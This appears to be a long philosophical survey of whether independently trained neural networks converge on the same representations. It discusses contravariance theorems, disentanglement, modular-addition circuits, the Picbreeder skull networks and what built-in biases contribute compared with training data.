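In 2024 Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins gave the name "contravariance principle" to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions for a network of a given size. It may explain why networks trained on demanding visual tasks come to resemble the visual cortex, which evolution and experience shaped for similar tasks. Cao and Yamins stated the idea informally, and *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns it into a set of theorems.

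In Yamins and Nayebi's terms, two networks agree weakly at a layer if a linear map connects their vectors, and strongly if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. They prove that two networks that agree weakly at two successive layers also agree strongly at the earlier layer, for every unit used for the task.

The proof depends on the simple function that each unit applies to its sum, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. Suppose a layer of network A has two units with sums z₁ and z₂, and the corresponding layer of B has the same information rotated by 45 degrees, with sums (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A linear map connects the two layers before negative sums become zero, but not afterwards. For the sums (1, −1) and (1, 0), A outputs (1, 0) both times, while B outputs (0, 1.41) for the first and (0.71, 0.71) for the second. A linear map can therefore connect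 the networks both before and after this step only if their units line up.

A unit counts as used if its sum crosses zero for some inputs and the next layer depends on its output. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of used units a layer needs to solve it. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 60 used ones, at least 60 per cent of the units must match.

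A further theorem drops the assumption that the networks agree at two layers. If two networks agree weakly at their final layer, and no layer contains redundant units, the agreement spreads backwards one layer at a time until the units match at every layer. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. There are exceptions, but they make up a vanishingly small share of the possible weight settings, much as a line takes up no area on a page.

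This would be an impressive explanation of convergence if real networks met the conditions. The basic theorems cover networks with similar layered designs, the same kind of unit and no redundancy. Training must also not steer networks towards the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but they haven't ruled it out. Real networks also agree only approximately at their final layers. A version of the theorem allows for this, but the maximum error can grow with each layer further back. If it doubled at every layer, it would be 1,024 times as large ten layers back. Yamins and Nayebi haven't yet calculated the actual growth rates.

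The evidence from GPT-2 suggests that some of these conditions fail. Yamins and Nayebi extend their results to transformers and predict matching units in the part of the network that Gurnee and colleagues examined. Yet only about 1.3 per cent of the units in the medium-sized GPT-2 had a close counterpart in copies trained from other seeds. Either those networks are highly redundant, or their outputs weren't similar enough to make their units match. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that large networks use most of their units, since adding more keeps improving performance, but they say that only experiments such as removing units or narrowing the layers can show whether this is true.

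Redundant units could also explain some low RSA scores. If network A has one copy of a unit and network B has ten, a linear map can compensate for the extra copies, but RSA distances include all ten. Two networks whose units match perfectly could therefore score poorly. This may account for part of the disagreement that Mehrer and colleagues found between image classifiers, though nobody has checked.

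Contravariance is also narrower than the Platonic hypothesis, because it concerns only solutions to the same task. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement between networks trained on different tasks, but they have no theorem for that case.

### Why data can't choose the axes

Many researchers hoped that a network could discover the separate factors behind its data without labels, such as the size and brightness of a simple object in pictures. A representation with one unit for each factor is called disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning such a representation without labels is impossible without inductive biases.

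Suppose that size (s) and brightness (t) vary independently and that each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and the same spread. A plot of many objects, with size along one axis and brightness along the other, is a round cloud of points. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

u = (s + t)/√2, v = (s − t)/√2

Suppose the objects in a set of pictures vary in size, s, and brightness, t, and that these follow independent bell curves of equal width. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors, u and v, which are also independent bell curves, and the cloud of data points looks the same from the new axes. But increasing the size alone now changes both u and v. A program that draws pictures from s and t could be rewritten to draw them from u and v, and it would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. So no number of pictures could show which pair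 of factors is the real one. A learner that divides the world into SIZE and BRIGHTNESS and one that divides it into BIG-AND-BRIGHT and BIG-BUT-DIM fit the data equally well.

The trick also works when the cloud is not round. If size and brightness were spread evenly over a square, a simple rotation would turn the square into a diamond, which would be visible in the data. But one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The result fills the original square evenly and still mixes the factors. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that there are infinitely many such ways to mix any two or more independent factors with smooth distributions of this sort.

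This is consistent with the positive results above. Because CKA, RSA and the neighbour measure ignore rotations, two learners with these different factors could get perfect scores on all three. High scores can show that networks share a geometry, but not that they divide it into the same factors.

How much this matters depends on what a concept is. If a concept is a region in a space of similarities, as Churchland thought, rotating the space leaves the concept unchanged, because the small bright objects stay close together. If having the concept SIZE requires a part of the network that responds only to size, the data don't determine whether a learner has it.

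Locatello and colleagues point out that the task may still be feasible in practice despite their theorem, because real data have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. In a film, for example, an object may look larger as it comes closer while its brightness stays the same. A learner biased towards factors that change one at a time would favour size and brightness over mixtures of the two. This works only if the learner has the right bias and the data suit it.

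They also tested six existing methods on seven collections of simple images, training more than 12,000 models with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the strength of each method's pressure towards separate factors seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the successful models without consulting the true factors. Every model had the same architecture, so these results show how much representations can vary even when the data and most of the endowment stay fixed.

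### Equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

The strongest positive theorem about realistic networks applies to a model that computes a vector f(x) for its input and compares it with a vector g(y) for each possible output:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Language models have this form, with tokens as the outputs, and so do many image classifiers. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theorem that if two such models give every output exactly the same probability for every input, their vectors f(x) differ only by a linear map.

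To see why, take any output y₀ as a reference point. The formula implies that

ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)]

The left side is the same for both models because they assign the same probabilities. Each output y gives one equation, and with enough independent equations, a fixed linear rule converts one model's f(x) into the other's. This requires more possible outputs than numbers in f(x). GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors at most a few thousand numbers long. A classifier with ten labels meets it only if its last representation has at most nine units.

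The theorem covers only f(x), not the earlier layers. It also allows the two models' representations to differ by any invertible linear map, so the distances within them may differ. No two separately trained networks give exactly equal probabilities, so it matters for the argument from convergence whether *nearly* equal probabilities are enough.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that they aren't, at least by the usual measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average over the data of

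Σ p(y | x) · ln [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

where p and p′ are the probabilities from the two models. It is zero if they are identical, and it gives very little weight to outputs that both models consider improbable.

Two models can give almost the same answers even though no linear map turns one model's arrangement of labels into the other's. For example, two classifiers might each arrange the vectors g(y) for the same six labels in a circle, 60 degrees apart, with the photographs of each kind clustered in the direction of their label. Cats are between dogs and horses in one model and between ships and lorries in the other. If the label vectors are 18 units long and the photographs' vectors are one unit long, both models give a photograph of a cat a probability above 99.9 per cent of being a cat. The next most likely labels are "dog" and "horse" in the first model and "ship" and "lorry" in the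 second, but each has a probability of only about one in 8,000.

In a simulation built this way, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear correlation between the two representations stayed at about 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on labelled photographs pushes networks in this direction because it rewards a model for giving the correct label a probability close to 1, regardless of how the model ranks the other labels.

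Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real classifiers. They repeatedly trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, with a final representation of only two numbers. In that representation, lorries were always next to cars, but their other neighbour was ships in one run and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same error on new photographs, and the correlation between their representations was 0.55. However, the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, higher than anywhere in the simulation. Because the networks were similarly accurate but did not give nearly equal answers, they illustrate a weaker point than the theorem. Using only two dimensions for ten categories probably also made disagreement more likely, since a category on a ring can have only two immediate neighbours.

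Nielsen and colleagues also report a more favourable result, using a stricter distance between models that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so that very improbable outputs count too. If two models are very close by this measure, their representations must be similar. The photograph classifiers weren't close enough for this guarantee to apply. But in tests on artificial data, networks with wider layers were closer to each other and had more similar representations, which supports Huh and colleagues' claim about larger networks.

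Some of the evidence that would determine a representation is in the outputs a network almost never produces. A label such as "cat" doesn't indicate whether cats are more like dogs or ships. Text provides more of this information because the same words can have several plausible continuations, but even in text, most tokens have almost no chance of appearing at any given point.

### Machines with hidden states

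Another line of work addresses the same question for a learner's model of how the world changes over time. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, treats such a model as a machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, produces an observation with some probability, and moves to another state. Different machines can behave the same way. For example, a machine needs only two states to produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, but a machine with four states can also produce this sequence. In this case, merging states that behave alike reduces the larger machine to the smaller one.

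Machines with the same behaviour don't always reduce to a single smallest machine. Cifuentes proves that allowing small errors doesn't fix this, because some behaviours have implementations with very different structures. The smallest machine is unique in two restricted families. In one, the last state, action and observation together determine the next state. In the other, the states are vectors and every update is linear. In both families, machines with nearly the same behaviour also have nearly the same minimal structure, given some further technical conditions.

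The proof for linear machines shows that the difference between structures is at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. Nielsen and colleagues couldn't get this kind of stability from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof is relevant to neural networks only if they contain machines of these kinds. Earlier experiments found some evidence of the first kind inside transformers, but Cifuentes knows of none that found the second. Here too, behaviour determines structure only after something restricts which structures are possible.

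### Two ways to add on a clock

The theorems leave open what networks do in practice when a task has several exact solutions. Modular addition is a good test because researchers have analyzed, unit by unit, networks that learned it. In modular addition, as on a clock face, the count starts again after reaching a fixed number called the modulus, so with a modulus of 12, 5 + 9 = 2.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe how the dispute developed. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers placed the numbers around a circle and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The angles add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. This method became known as the clock solution.

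Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found networks that used a different method, which they called the pizza. A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 5 and 9 lies on the line through the centre that joins 1 and 7. So do the midpoints for 0 and 2, 3 and 11, and every other pair that adds up to 2. A later layer can therefore work out the sum from the line. This fails for opposite numbers such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The networks get around this by using several circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers.

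Which solution a network learned depended on its design and training settings, and some networks learned both. This looks like a clear case against universality, because the networks learned different methods from identical data that included every sum.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the two methods are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be recovered from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3, 7 or 11, so the number is 11. The networks do something similar but less exact. A unit responds to sums that lie near one another on one of the circles, including many wrong answers. Units on other circles respond to other sets of sums, and the correct answer is the one they together support most strongly.

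Any two programs that add correctly have something in common if we describe them loosely enough, because both add. McCracken and colleagues' claim is more substantial because it could have been false. They calculated that the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler designs, across a wide range of moduli. The exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the input numbers, which use every available circle, or about half as many circles as the modulus.

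Even the shared algorithm doesn't specify which circles a network uses. McCracken and colleagues describe the selection as random. If the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by 2 turns the addition table into itself. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2, which is also correct. The doubled table contains the same sums, so the data can't determine whether a network uses the original circle or one that counts in twos. As with size and brightness, a symmetry in the data leaves several representations equally good, and the starting weights or some other accident of training determines which one the network learns.

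Whether modular addition supports Premise 1 depends on the level of description. Networks tend to share the general strategy, but they may differ in how they combine the two numbers and in which circles they use. They have converged if concepts correspond to the strategy, but only in part if concepts correspond to the features the strategy uses.

### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every position draws the picture. The picture therefore shows the network's entire behaviour. Drawing the activity of each internal unit as a picture also shows how the network builds up the skull.

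The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and a program made small random changes to the networks behind them to produce the next generation. These changes could add units and connections as well as alter weights. The skull came out of this process without anyone having set out to make one.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers and random starting weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the finished skull. Its picture was effectively identical to the original.

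The two networks had very different internal units. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close one eye while leaving the rest recognisable. In the trained network, the units showed an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing any of its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured and entangled because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces that interfere with one another.

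The trained network might contain the same features spread across many units, as the rotation example suggests. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking at combinations of units and by changing many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in sensible ways. They got similar results for two other pictures and when they trained networks with the standard kind of unit. These checks make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, though they rely largely on people judging pictures by eye.

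The contrast doesn't refute contravariance, because Yamins and Nayebi's theorems don't apply to this case. Drawing one picture is easy for a network of this size, and the rearranged network is far from minimal, since many of its units only carry information from one layer to the next. It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. Kumar and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate machinery for each. They admit that such signs are harder to find in larger models, although the fracture could persist inside a model that gives the right answers.

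The skulls do show that complete agreement in behaviour isn't enough to determine a representation, even in networks with the same architecture. Nielsen and colleagues' classifiers still differed in their answers, which a more sensitive test could detect, but the two skull networks leave almost nothing for a test of behaviour to detect. They differ in their history, since one evolved through generations of small changes that people found interesting and the other was trained directly towards a fixed target. If having the concept SYMMETRY means using the same machinery for both halves of a face, the evolved network comes much closer to having it, although both networks draw the same symmetrical skull.

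## What the networks share before training

The difference inside the two skull networks must come from how they got their weights, one through evolution on Picbreeder and the other through gradient descent, the usual training method. The learning rule is part of what a network has before training, and almost all the networks compared so far used the same one. If a different learning history can change a representation this much, a shared learning rule may explain some of the agreement between networks.

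Premise 3 attributes everything the networks share to the data and the world. Mill's method supports that conclusion only if the cases have a single relevant circumstance in common, but networks A and B also share their design, objective and learning rule. Changing the seed rules out only the seed as an explanation for the convergence. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier research attributed convergence to scale and objectives as well as to shared data.

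A subtler problem with Premise 2 is that, although a difference can't explain a similarity, networks that differ in one respect can be alike in another. Networks A and B start with different weights, but the same random process generated both sets, and engineers tune that process so that signals neither shrink nor grow too much as they pass through the layers. A convolutional network and a vision transformer have different designs, but both begin by processing small patches of the image. Networks can therefore differ in every part and still share a relevant bias.

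Convolution is a good example of such a bias. A unit that receives every pixel of a 32-by-32 picture needs 1,024 weights, while a convolutional unit that receives a patch of perhaps 3 by 3 pixels needs nine. The layer uses the same nine weights at every position. So even before training, it combines neighbouring pixels and processes a whisker the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, uses a greyscale photograph of his cat to explain why a network's built-in biases matter. The photograph has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible levels each, so it is one of 256^1,542,984 possible images of that size. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, and a network without a suitable bias would have no basis for handling the rest. Poldrack concludes that networks recognise objects well to the extent that their built-in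 biases match the structure of the physical world.

Engineers borrowed convolution from animal visual systems and kept it because it worked. They also try many versions of other parts of a design and keep those that score well on popular benchmarks. Designs that would have led to other representations mostly disappear, so the networks available for comparison are a filtered sample. The world has affected these networks through the selection of designs as well as through the training data. This selection resembles natural selection, which modern nativists usually think is the source of innate structure.

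### Two ways to vary a learner

An experimenter can keep the data fixed and change what the networks start with, or do the reverse. The first tests whether a feature needs particular starting conditions, and the second tests whether it needs particular data. If the feature still appears after either change, the properties that changed weren't needed for it. This doesn't show that what stayed the same was enough by itself to produce the feature.

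Training a network from a new seed changes its initial weights but keeps the training data the same. Nativists about humans argue from the uniform development of children in different surroundings that what the children share is innate. The argument from convergence reverses this reasoning, inferring from similar representations in networks with different initial weights that the similarity comes from the training data. The nativist has to assume that the children's different experiences have nothing relevant in common, though all children live among solid objects and people who talk. The argument from convergence depends on the assumption that the networks have nothing relevant in common before training.

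Some philosophers define innateness by the nativist's test. In 1998 Elliott Sober proposed that a trait is innate, for a given set of genes, if it would appear across a range of environments. Whether a trait is innate then depends on the range chosen. The definition also seems too broad, since people in every normal environment come to believe that water is wet, and they presumably learn it.

Suppose edge detectors form from every seed and with every kind of picture. They would be innate on Sober's definition, because they are invariant across environments. But under the argument from convergence, their invariance across starting weights would be a sign that they come from the data. Since both kinds of invariance hold, neither alone can settle whether the detectors are innate or come from the data.

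### A feature that needs both

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that when causes interact, there may be no fact about how much each contributed. If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks each person laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't say how much of the wall each built. We can still measure how much of the variation in a population is associated with each cause, but the answer depends on the population.

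The previous section described a learner biased towards factors that change one at a time. Given films in which objects grow larger without growing brighter, a network with this bias could form a unit for size alone. Suppose an experimenter trains 100 networks from different seeds in each of four conditions and counts how many form that unit.

| | Size and brightness change separately | Size and brightness always change together |
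|---|---|---|
| Networks with the bias | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Networks without the bias | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The feature needs both the films and the bias. A researcher who studies only the top row will correctly find that the films make all the difference and the seed makes none, and might naturally conclude that the data fixes the concept SIZE. Another who studies only the left column will find, also correctly, that the bias makes all the difference.

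Dividing the credit between the bias and the films doesn't help, because their shares depend on how common each is among the networks. If each network counts as 1 when it has the unit and 0 when it doesn't, a standard analysis of variance assigns a third of the variation to the bias, a third to the films and a third to their combination. If nine networks in ten have the bias and the films remain evenly split, the films' share rises to 82 per cent and the bias's share falls to 9, though no network learns any differently. If every network has the bias, the films account for all the variation.

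Real collections of networks are probably closer to the lopsided case, because engineers keep the biases that work. The number experiments by Fu and colleagues had a structure similar to the table's, because the last digit was readable only when both the text and the design were suitable.

### Experiments that change one factor at a time

The best evidence on which factors matter comes from comparisons that hold most of them constant. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, measured how well vision models predict activity in the human visual system. Their preprint, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, describes 224 models chosen for such comparisons. In these comparisons, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well, and so did purely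 visual models and models that also learned from captions. The training images made the largest difference.

This favours the data as the explanation, but Conwell and colleagues caution that the usual method for linking models to brains may be too flexible, because many models predicted brain activity equally well even though their representations clearly differed. If so, the method could also miss differences due to architecture.

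In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's DINOv3, which learns from images without labels, varying the model's size, the length of training and the type of image. They used a linear map from each network's vectors to predict brain recordings of people viewing the same pictures, and scored the network by the correlation between the predicted and actual recordings.

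The correlation, averaged over the brain scans, was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it, with a peak of 0.45 at the best-predicted location. Size had a smaller effect. Among the four smaller versions, the score rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. These results don't establish that training is several times as important as size, because the experiment compared no training with a great deal of training but didn't test a poor design. Even the smallest network had twelve layers and the full DINOv3 design.

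To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three identical networks on ten million images each. One received ordinary photographs, another satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells. Training made all three more similar to the brain, but photographs had the largest effect, even for the early visual areas that respond to simple features, so the data clearly matters. But the networks trained only on satellite images or cells also became more similar to the brain, which had not learned from images of either kind. A nativist would expect this agreement despite different experience. The researchers attribute it to low-level statistics that all three kinds of image share. That is plausible, but the networks' shared design could explain it equally well, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

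They conclude that the architecture supplies a potential that needs data to be realised, and present this interaction as a framework for the debate between nativism and empiricism. But every network in the study had the same objective and a hierarchy of layers, so the study can't show what either contributes.

The training objective may matter a good deal. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, used CKA to compare every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections. Pairs that agreed most on one collection tended to agree most on others, with an average correlation of 0.76 between collections. The correlation was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between labelled-image classifiers and models trained on images with captions. Architecture made almost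 no difference, and size made less difference than the objective.

These figures describe how stable agreement is rather than how strong it is, so two models that disagree to the same degree on every collection count as perfectly consistent. In absolute terms, the image–text models were the most alike, whatever their architecture. The effects of objective and data are hard to separate, because all the models trained on the very largest collections were image–text models and all those trained on one large labelled collection were classifiers. Training data seemed to matter little, but Ciernik and colleagues had excluded models trained on specialised or synthetic images, and they found that less diverse data did affect consistency. Here too, how important a factor appears depends on how much of its range the researchers included.

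### Shared dimensions in 162 models

In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) investigated what vision models share and which design choices are responsible. They ran 162 models on 22,248 pictures of objects and made a table of similarities for each model. They then broke each table into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a score of zero or more. A dimension might give high scores to animals, or to anything red. To measure a dimension's universality, they matched it with a dimension in each of the other models and averaged the agreement, correcting for chance.

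The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Volunteers could make little sense of the least universal dimensions and labelled 78 per cent of them neither visual nor conceptual. They gave that label to 4 per cent of the most universal dimensions and judged about 80 per cent to be at least partly conceptual. This adds to the earlier evidence on image classifiers, which was mostly about simple features.

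No single design choice explained universality. Among 64 models trained on the same labelled photographs, architecture had no significant effect, and size had none across the whole set. But the architecture groups were very unequal, with only three hybrids and six models of another type. The results are compatible with architecture explaining anywhere from none to 29 per cent of the variation.

The task did have a clear effect in one comparison. Mahner and colleagues examined 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, such as removing noise, judging depth or recognising objects. The kind of task explained about 60 per cent of the variation in universality, and tasks that required classifying objects or scenes produced the most universal dimensions. These networks all scored low compared with the full set, so the result may not extend to stronger models.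 Still, it suggests that the shared dimensions look conceptual partly because many of the 162 models learned to sort pictures into categories that people had named, and those categories resemble the ones in the test pictures.

Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) makes the strongest case against explaining agreement between networks by their shared design. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a set that all the networks shared. These universal dimensions were also the ones that best matched human brain scans. Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of them with little effect on its similarity to the brain. Brains have no optimiser written by engineers, so including them extends the comparison to a far wider range of starting conditions than any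 collection of networks covers.

That weakens the rival explanation without ruling it out. Brains and networks still share some built-in structure, because engineers copied local receptive fields and successive stages of processing from brains. A representation with fewer than ten dimensions is also coarse, which fits the earlier finding that agreement is best for broad distinctions. A network's design can affect finer properties even when the data are held fixed. In *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) trained three architectures from scratch on the same kind of biological images and found that architecture influenced the size of the features each extracted.

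These comparisons can't reveal the effect of a factor that every network shares, such as gradient descent, however large that effect is. A shared factor can't explain any difference between the networks, so adding more models that share it won't help.

### Networks with no training at all

One way to separate what a network starts with from what it learns is to study it before training. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that a convolutional network with random weights already contains units that each respond most to a particular number of dots. In the same year, Seungdae Baek and colleagues reported units in untrained networks that respond more to faces than to other objects. Both groups proposed these networks as models of how an animal could have such abilities without experience.

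Kim and colleagues explain number-selective units as combinations of simpler ones. Suppose one unit's output rises until there are four dots and then stays level, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 for one to seven dots. Another unit's output stays level until there are four dots and then falls, giving 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1. A third unit that adds these outputs together gives 5, 6, 7, 8, 7, 6, 5, so it responds most to four dots. Random weights will produce many such combinations if a layer has enough units.

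Number and faces are two of nativists' favourite examples, but untrained units selective for them are weaker evidence for nativism than they seem. Baek and colleagues also found untrained units selective for various other objects, and nobody thinks that evolution or an engineer prepared the network for all of these. A more natural reading is that a large random network contains such a variety of responses that a researcher can find units that favour almost any visual category.

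In a layer of 40,000 units, a test for number selectivity that wrongly passes 1 per cent would select 400 even if none were selective, so units should count as selective only if they keep their preference on new and more varied pictures. Even a unit that passes has no role in the network until someone picks it out and connects it to a decision. Learning could use such a unit, but a preference for four dots is not enough to make it an innate concept of number.

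The brain comparisons gave a similar result. The untrained DINOv3 network's average score was a third of the trained network's, so random weights in a good architecture preserve some of the information that brains use. But its layers matched the brain's responses in the wrong order. Its deepest layers tended to match the fast, early responses, whereas the trained network's deepest layers matched the late ones.

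### The bias towards simple functions

A less visible part of the endowment is a tendency to compute simple functions. Even one unit has it before training. Take a unit with two inputs, each either +1 or −1, that answers "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

There are four possible pairs of inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules for answering yes or no. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, each of the six simplest rules comes up about 11 per cent of the time. These are always yes, always no, and the four rules that depend on only one input. Eight rules that depend on both inputs, such as "yes only if both are +1", come up about 4 per cent of the time each. The remaining two, "yes if the inputs match" and "yes if they differ", never come up, because no choice of weights produces them.

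A network with more layers can compute those two rules, but the lopsidedness remains. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. Of the 2¹²⁸ possible rules for such a network, simple ones turned up far more often than complex ones. In 2024, Damien Teney and colleagues showed that this bias depends on components such as the function inside each unit, and that one can build networks biased towards more complex rules. Engineers use components that favour simplicity, presumably because they give better results.

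According to *Representation Biases*, training also biases networks towards representing simple features more strongly than complex ones. This bias appears in several architectures and generally persists when researchers change the optimiser or add measures such as dropout. Networks also represent features that are common in the data more strongly than rare ones. In large language models, simple linear features dominate the representations, although the models also represent many complex features weakly.

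A shared preference of this kind can make networks agree even when the data doesn't require it. Suppose that both colour and shape perfectly separate fruit from tools in a set of training photographs, so a network could fit the data using either. If colour is the simpler cue for networks of this design, the shared preference will lead networks from every seed to use colour rather than shape, and they will agree closely.

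The bias also affects how researchers measure agreement. Suppose networks A and B both have a strong feature that separates items by 3 units, and each also has a weak feature that separates them by 1, but the weak features have nothing to do with each other or with the strong one. Each feature contributes to the similarity table in proportion to the square of its separation, so the contributions are 9 and 1. Their CKA is then

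CKA = 9² / (9² + 1²) = 81/82 ≈ 0.99

Half of each network's features have no counterpart in the other, yet the score is almost perfect. If simple features are usually the strong ones, high CKA and RSA scores may mostly reflect agreement about simple features. That agreement would still be real, but there would be less to explain, and a shared bias would be a good explanation for it.

### Which nativism this affects

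None of this vindicates nativism, because gradient descent and a preference for simple functions apply to any subject matter, and an empiricist can accept both. Buckner calls his position moderate empiricism for this reason. The *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* describes it as a modest empiricism with several domain-general faculties, which is much more than one simple rule of association. If the endowment that neural networks share is entirely domain-general, it is still false that no endowment is responsible for their agreement, but Buckner's empiricism is consistent with this.

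The open question is therefore whether anything the networks share before training is domain-specific. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* outlines a similar dispute in vision science. On some accounts, the visual system needs category-level guidance, such as separate long-range connections for animate and inanimate things, or mechanisms devoted to faces, bodies and scenes. On others, domain-general learning from the statistics of visual input is enough. The standard networks have no built-in wiring for faces or animals, yet many of them separate animals from vehicles. This is evidence that a learner with enough data can form such categories without domain-specific wiring. It doesn't show that children form them that way, since children may have much less data or different data.

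Convolution is harder to classify. It builds in the assumptions that neighbouring inputs belong together and that something's position doesn't affect what it is. A nativist could call these innate assumptions about space, but engineers also use convolution for sound and text, which suggests a general assumption about anything with an order or a layout.

Objectives are the other hard case. Predicting the next token isn't specific to any subject, but sorting photographs into ten named categories relies on categories that people chose. We could count the labels as data, since they come with the photographs, or as part of the objective, and so of the endowment. Either way, self-supervised networks are better evidence for an empiricist than networks trained with labels.

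### Evolving the starting weights

Grimmer (2026), in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, objects to using ordinary networks in the debate between empiricists and nativists. These networks usually start from random weights and apply a general-purpose learning rule to a vast amount of data. That is roughly what empiricists think a mind does, so engineers have built empiricism in "by engineering fiat". The networks' success can't count as a win over nativism, because no nativist alternative was tested. Grimmer compares an ordinary network to a submarine, which moves underwater but is of little use to a biologist studying fish.

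His remedy is to let simulated evolution choose the endowment. Each network's genes determine its starting weights and learning rule. The network learns from experience in an inner loop, representing one lifetime, while selection and mutation change the genes in an outer loop, representing many generations. Engineers call this two-level training meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) had already likened the outer loop to evolution.

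Grimmer's example is a flock of birds that must learn to identify predators, with different predators in each generation. Suppose each mistake carries a 10 per cent risk of death and each bird faces twenty attacks. A slow learner gets the first ten wrong and the rest right, and a fast learner gets only the first three wrong. They end up equally skilled, but the slow learner survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and the fast one with probability 0.9³, or 73 per cent. Fitness therefore depends on the whole course of learning. Biologists call the resulting pressure towards fast learning the Baldwin effect.

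Grimmer then derives how the genes change. If φ is the average genotype of a lineage, σ² its genetic variation and F its fitness, then from one generation to the next

new φ = old φ + σ² · ∇ log F + random noise

where ∇ log F is the direction in which a change of genes would raise log fitness fastest. This has nearly the same form as the rule for training a network's weights, so researchers could simulate evolution with the efficient tools they already use for training.

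The genetic change works partly through the starting weights and partly through the learning rule. Selection might build something useful for every generation into the starting weights, such as edge detection or a distinction between threats from the sky and from the ground. It might also protect what is innate by making some connections hard to change. Both would be nativist adaptations. Or it might improve the learning rule in ways that help with any subject, which would be an empiricist adaptation. Grimmer argues that the environment, rather than the programmer, would determine which kind evolves.

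He also thinks that evolution had a comparable amount of data. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, a single line of ancestors would have heard about 730 billion words, more than the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. But the comparison is weaker than these totals suggest, because a language model's weights change in response to every batch of text, while selection acts on who survives and reproduces, not on each word. At 25 years per generation, 100,000 years contain only 4,000 generations.

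So far, Grimmer has only derived the method and hasn't evolved any networks with it. The derivation assumes asexual reproduction, small and evenly spread mutations, and limited variation within each lineage. It also keeps the architecture fixed for simplicity, though Grimmer says the method could be extended to architectures. Fixing it leaves out an important part of what evolution did, and an engineer still chooses a large part of the endowment.

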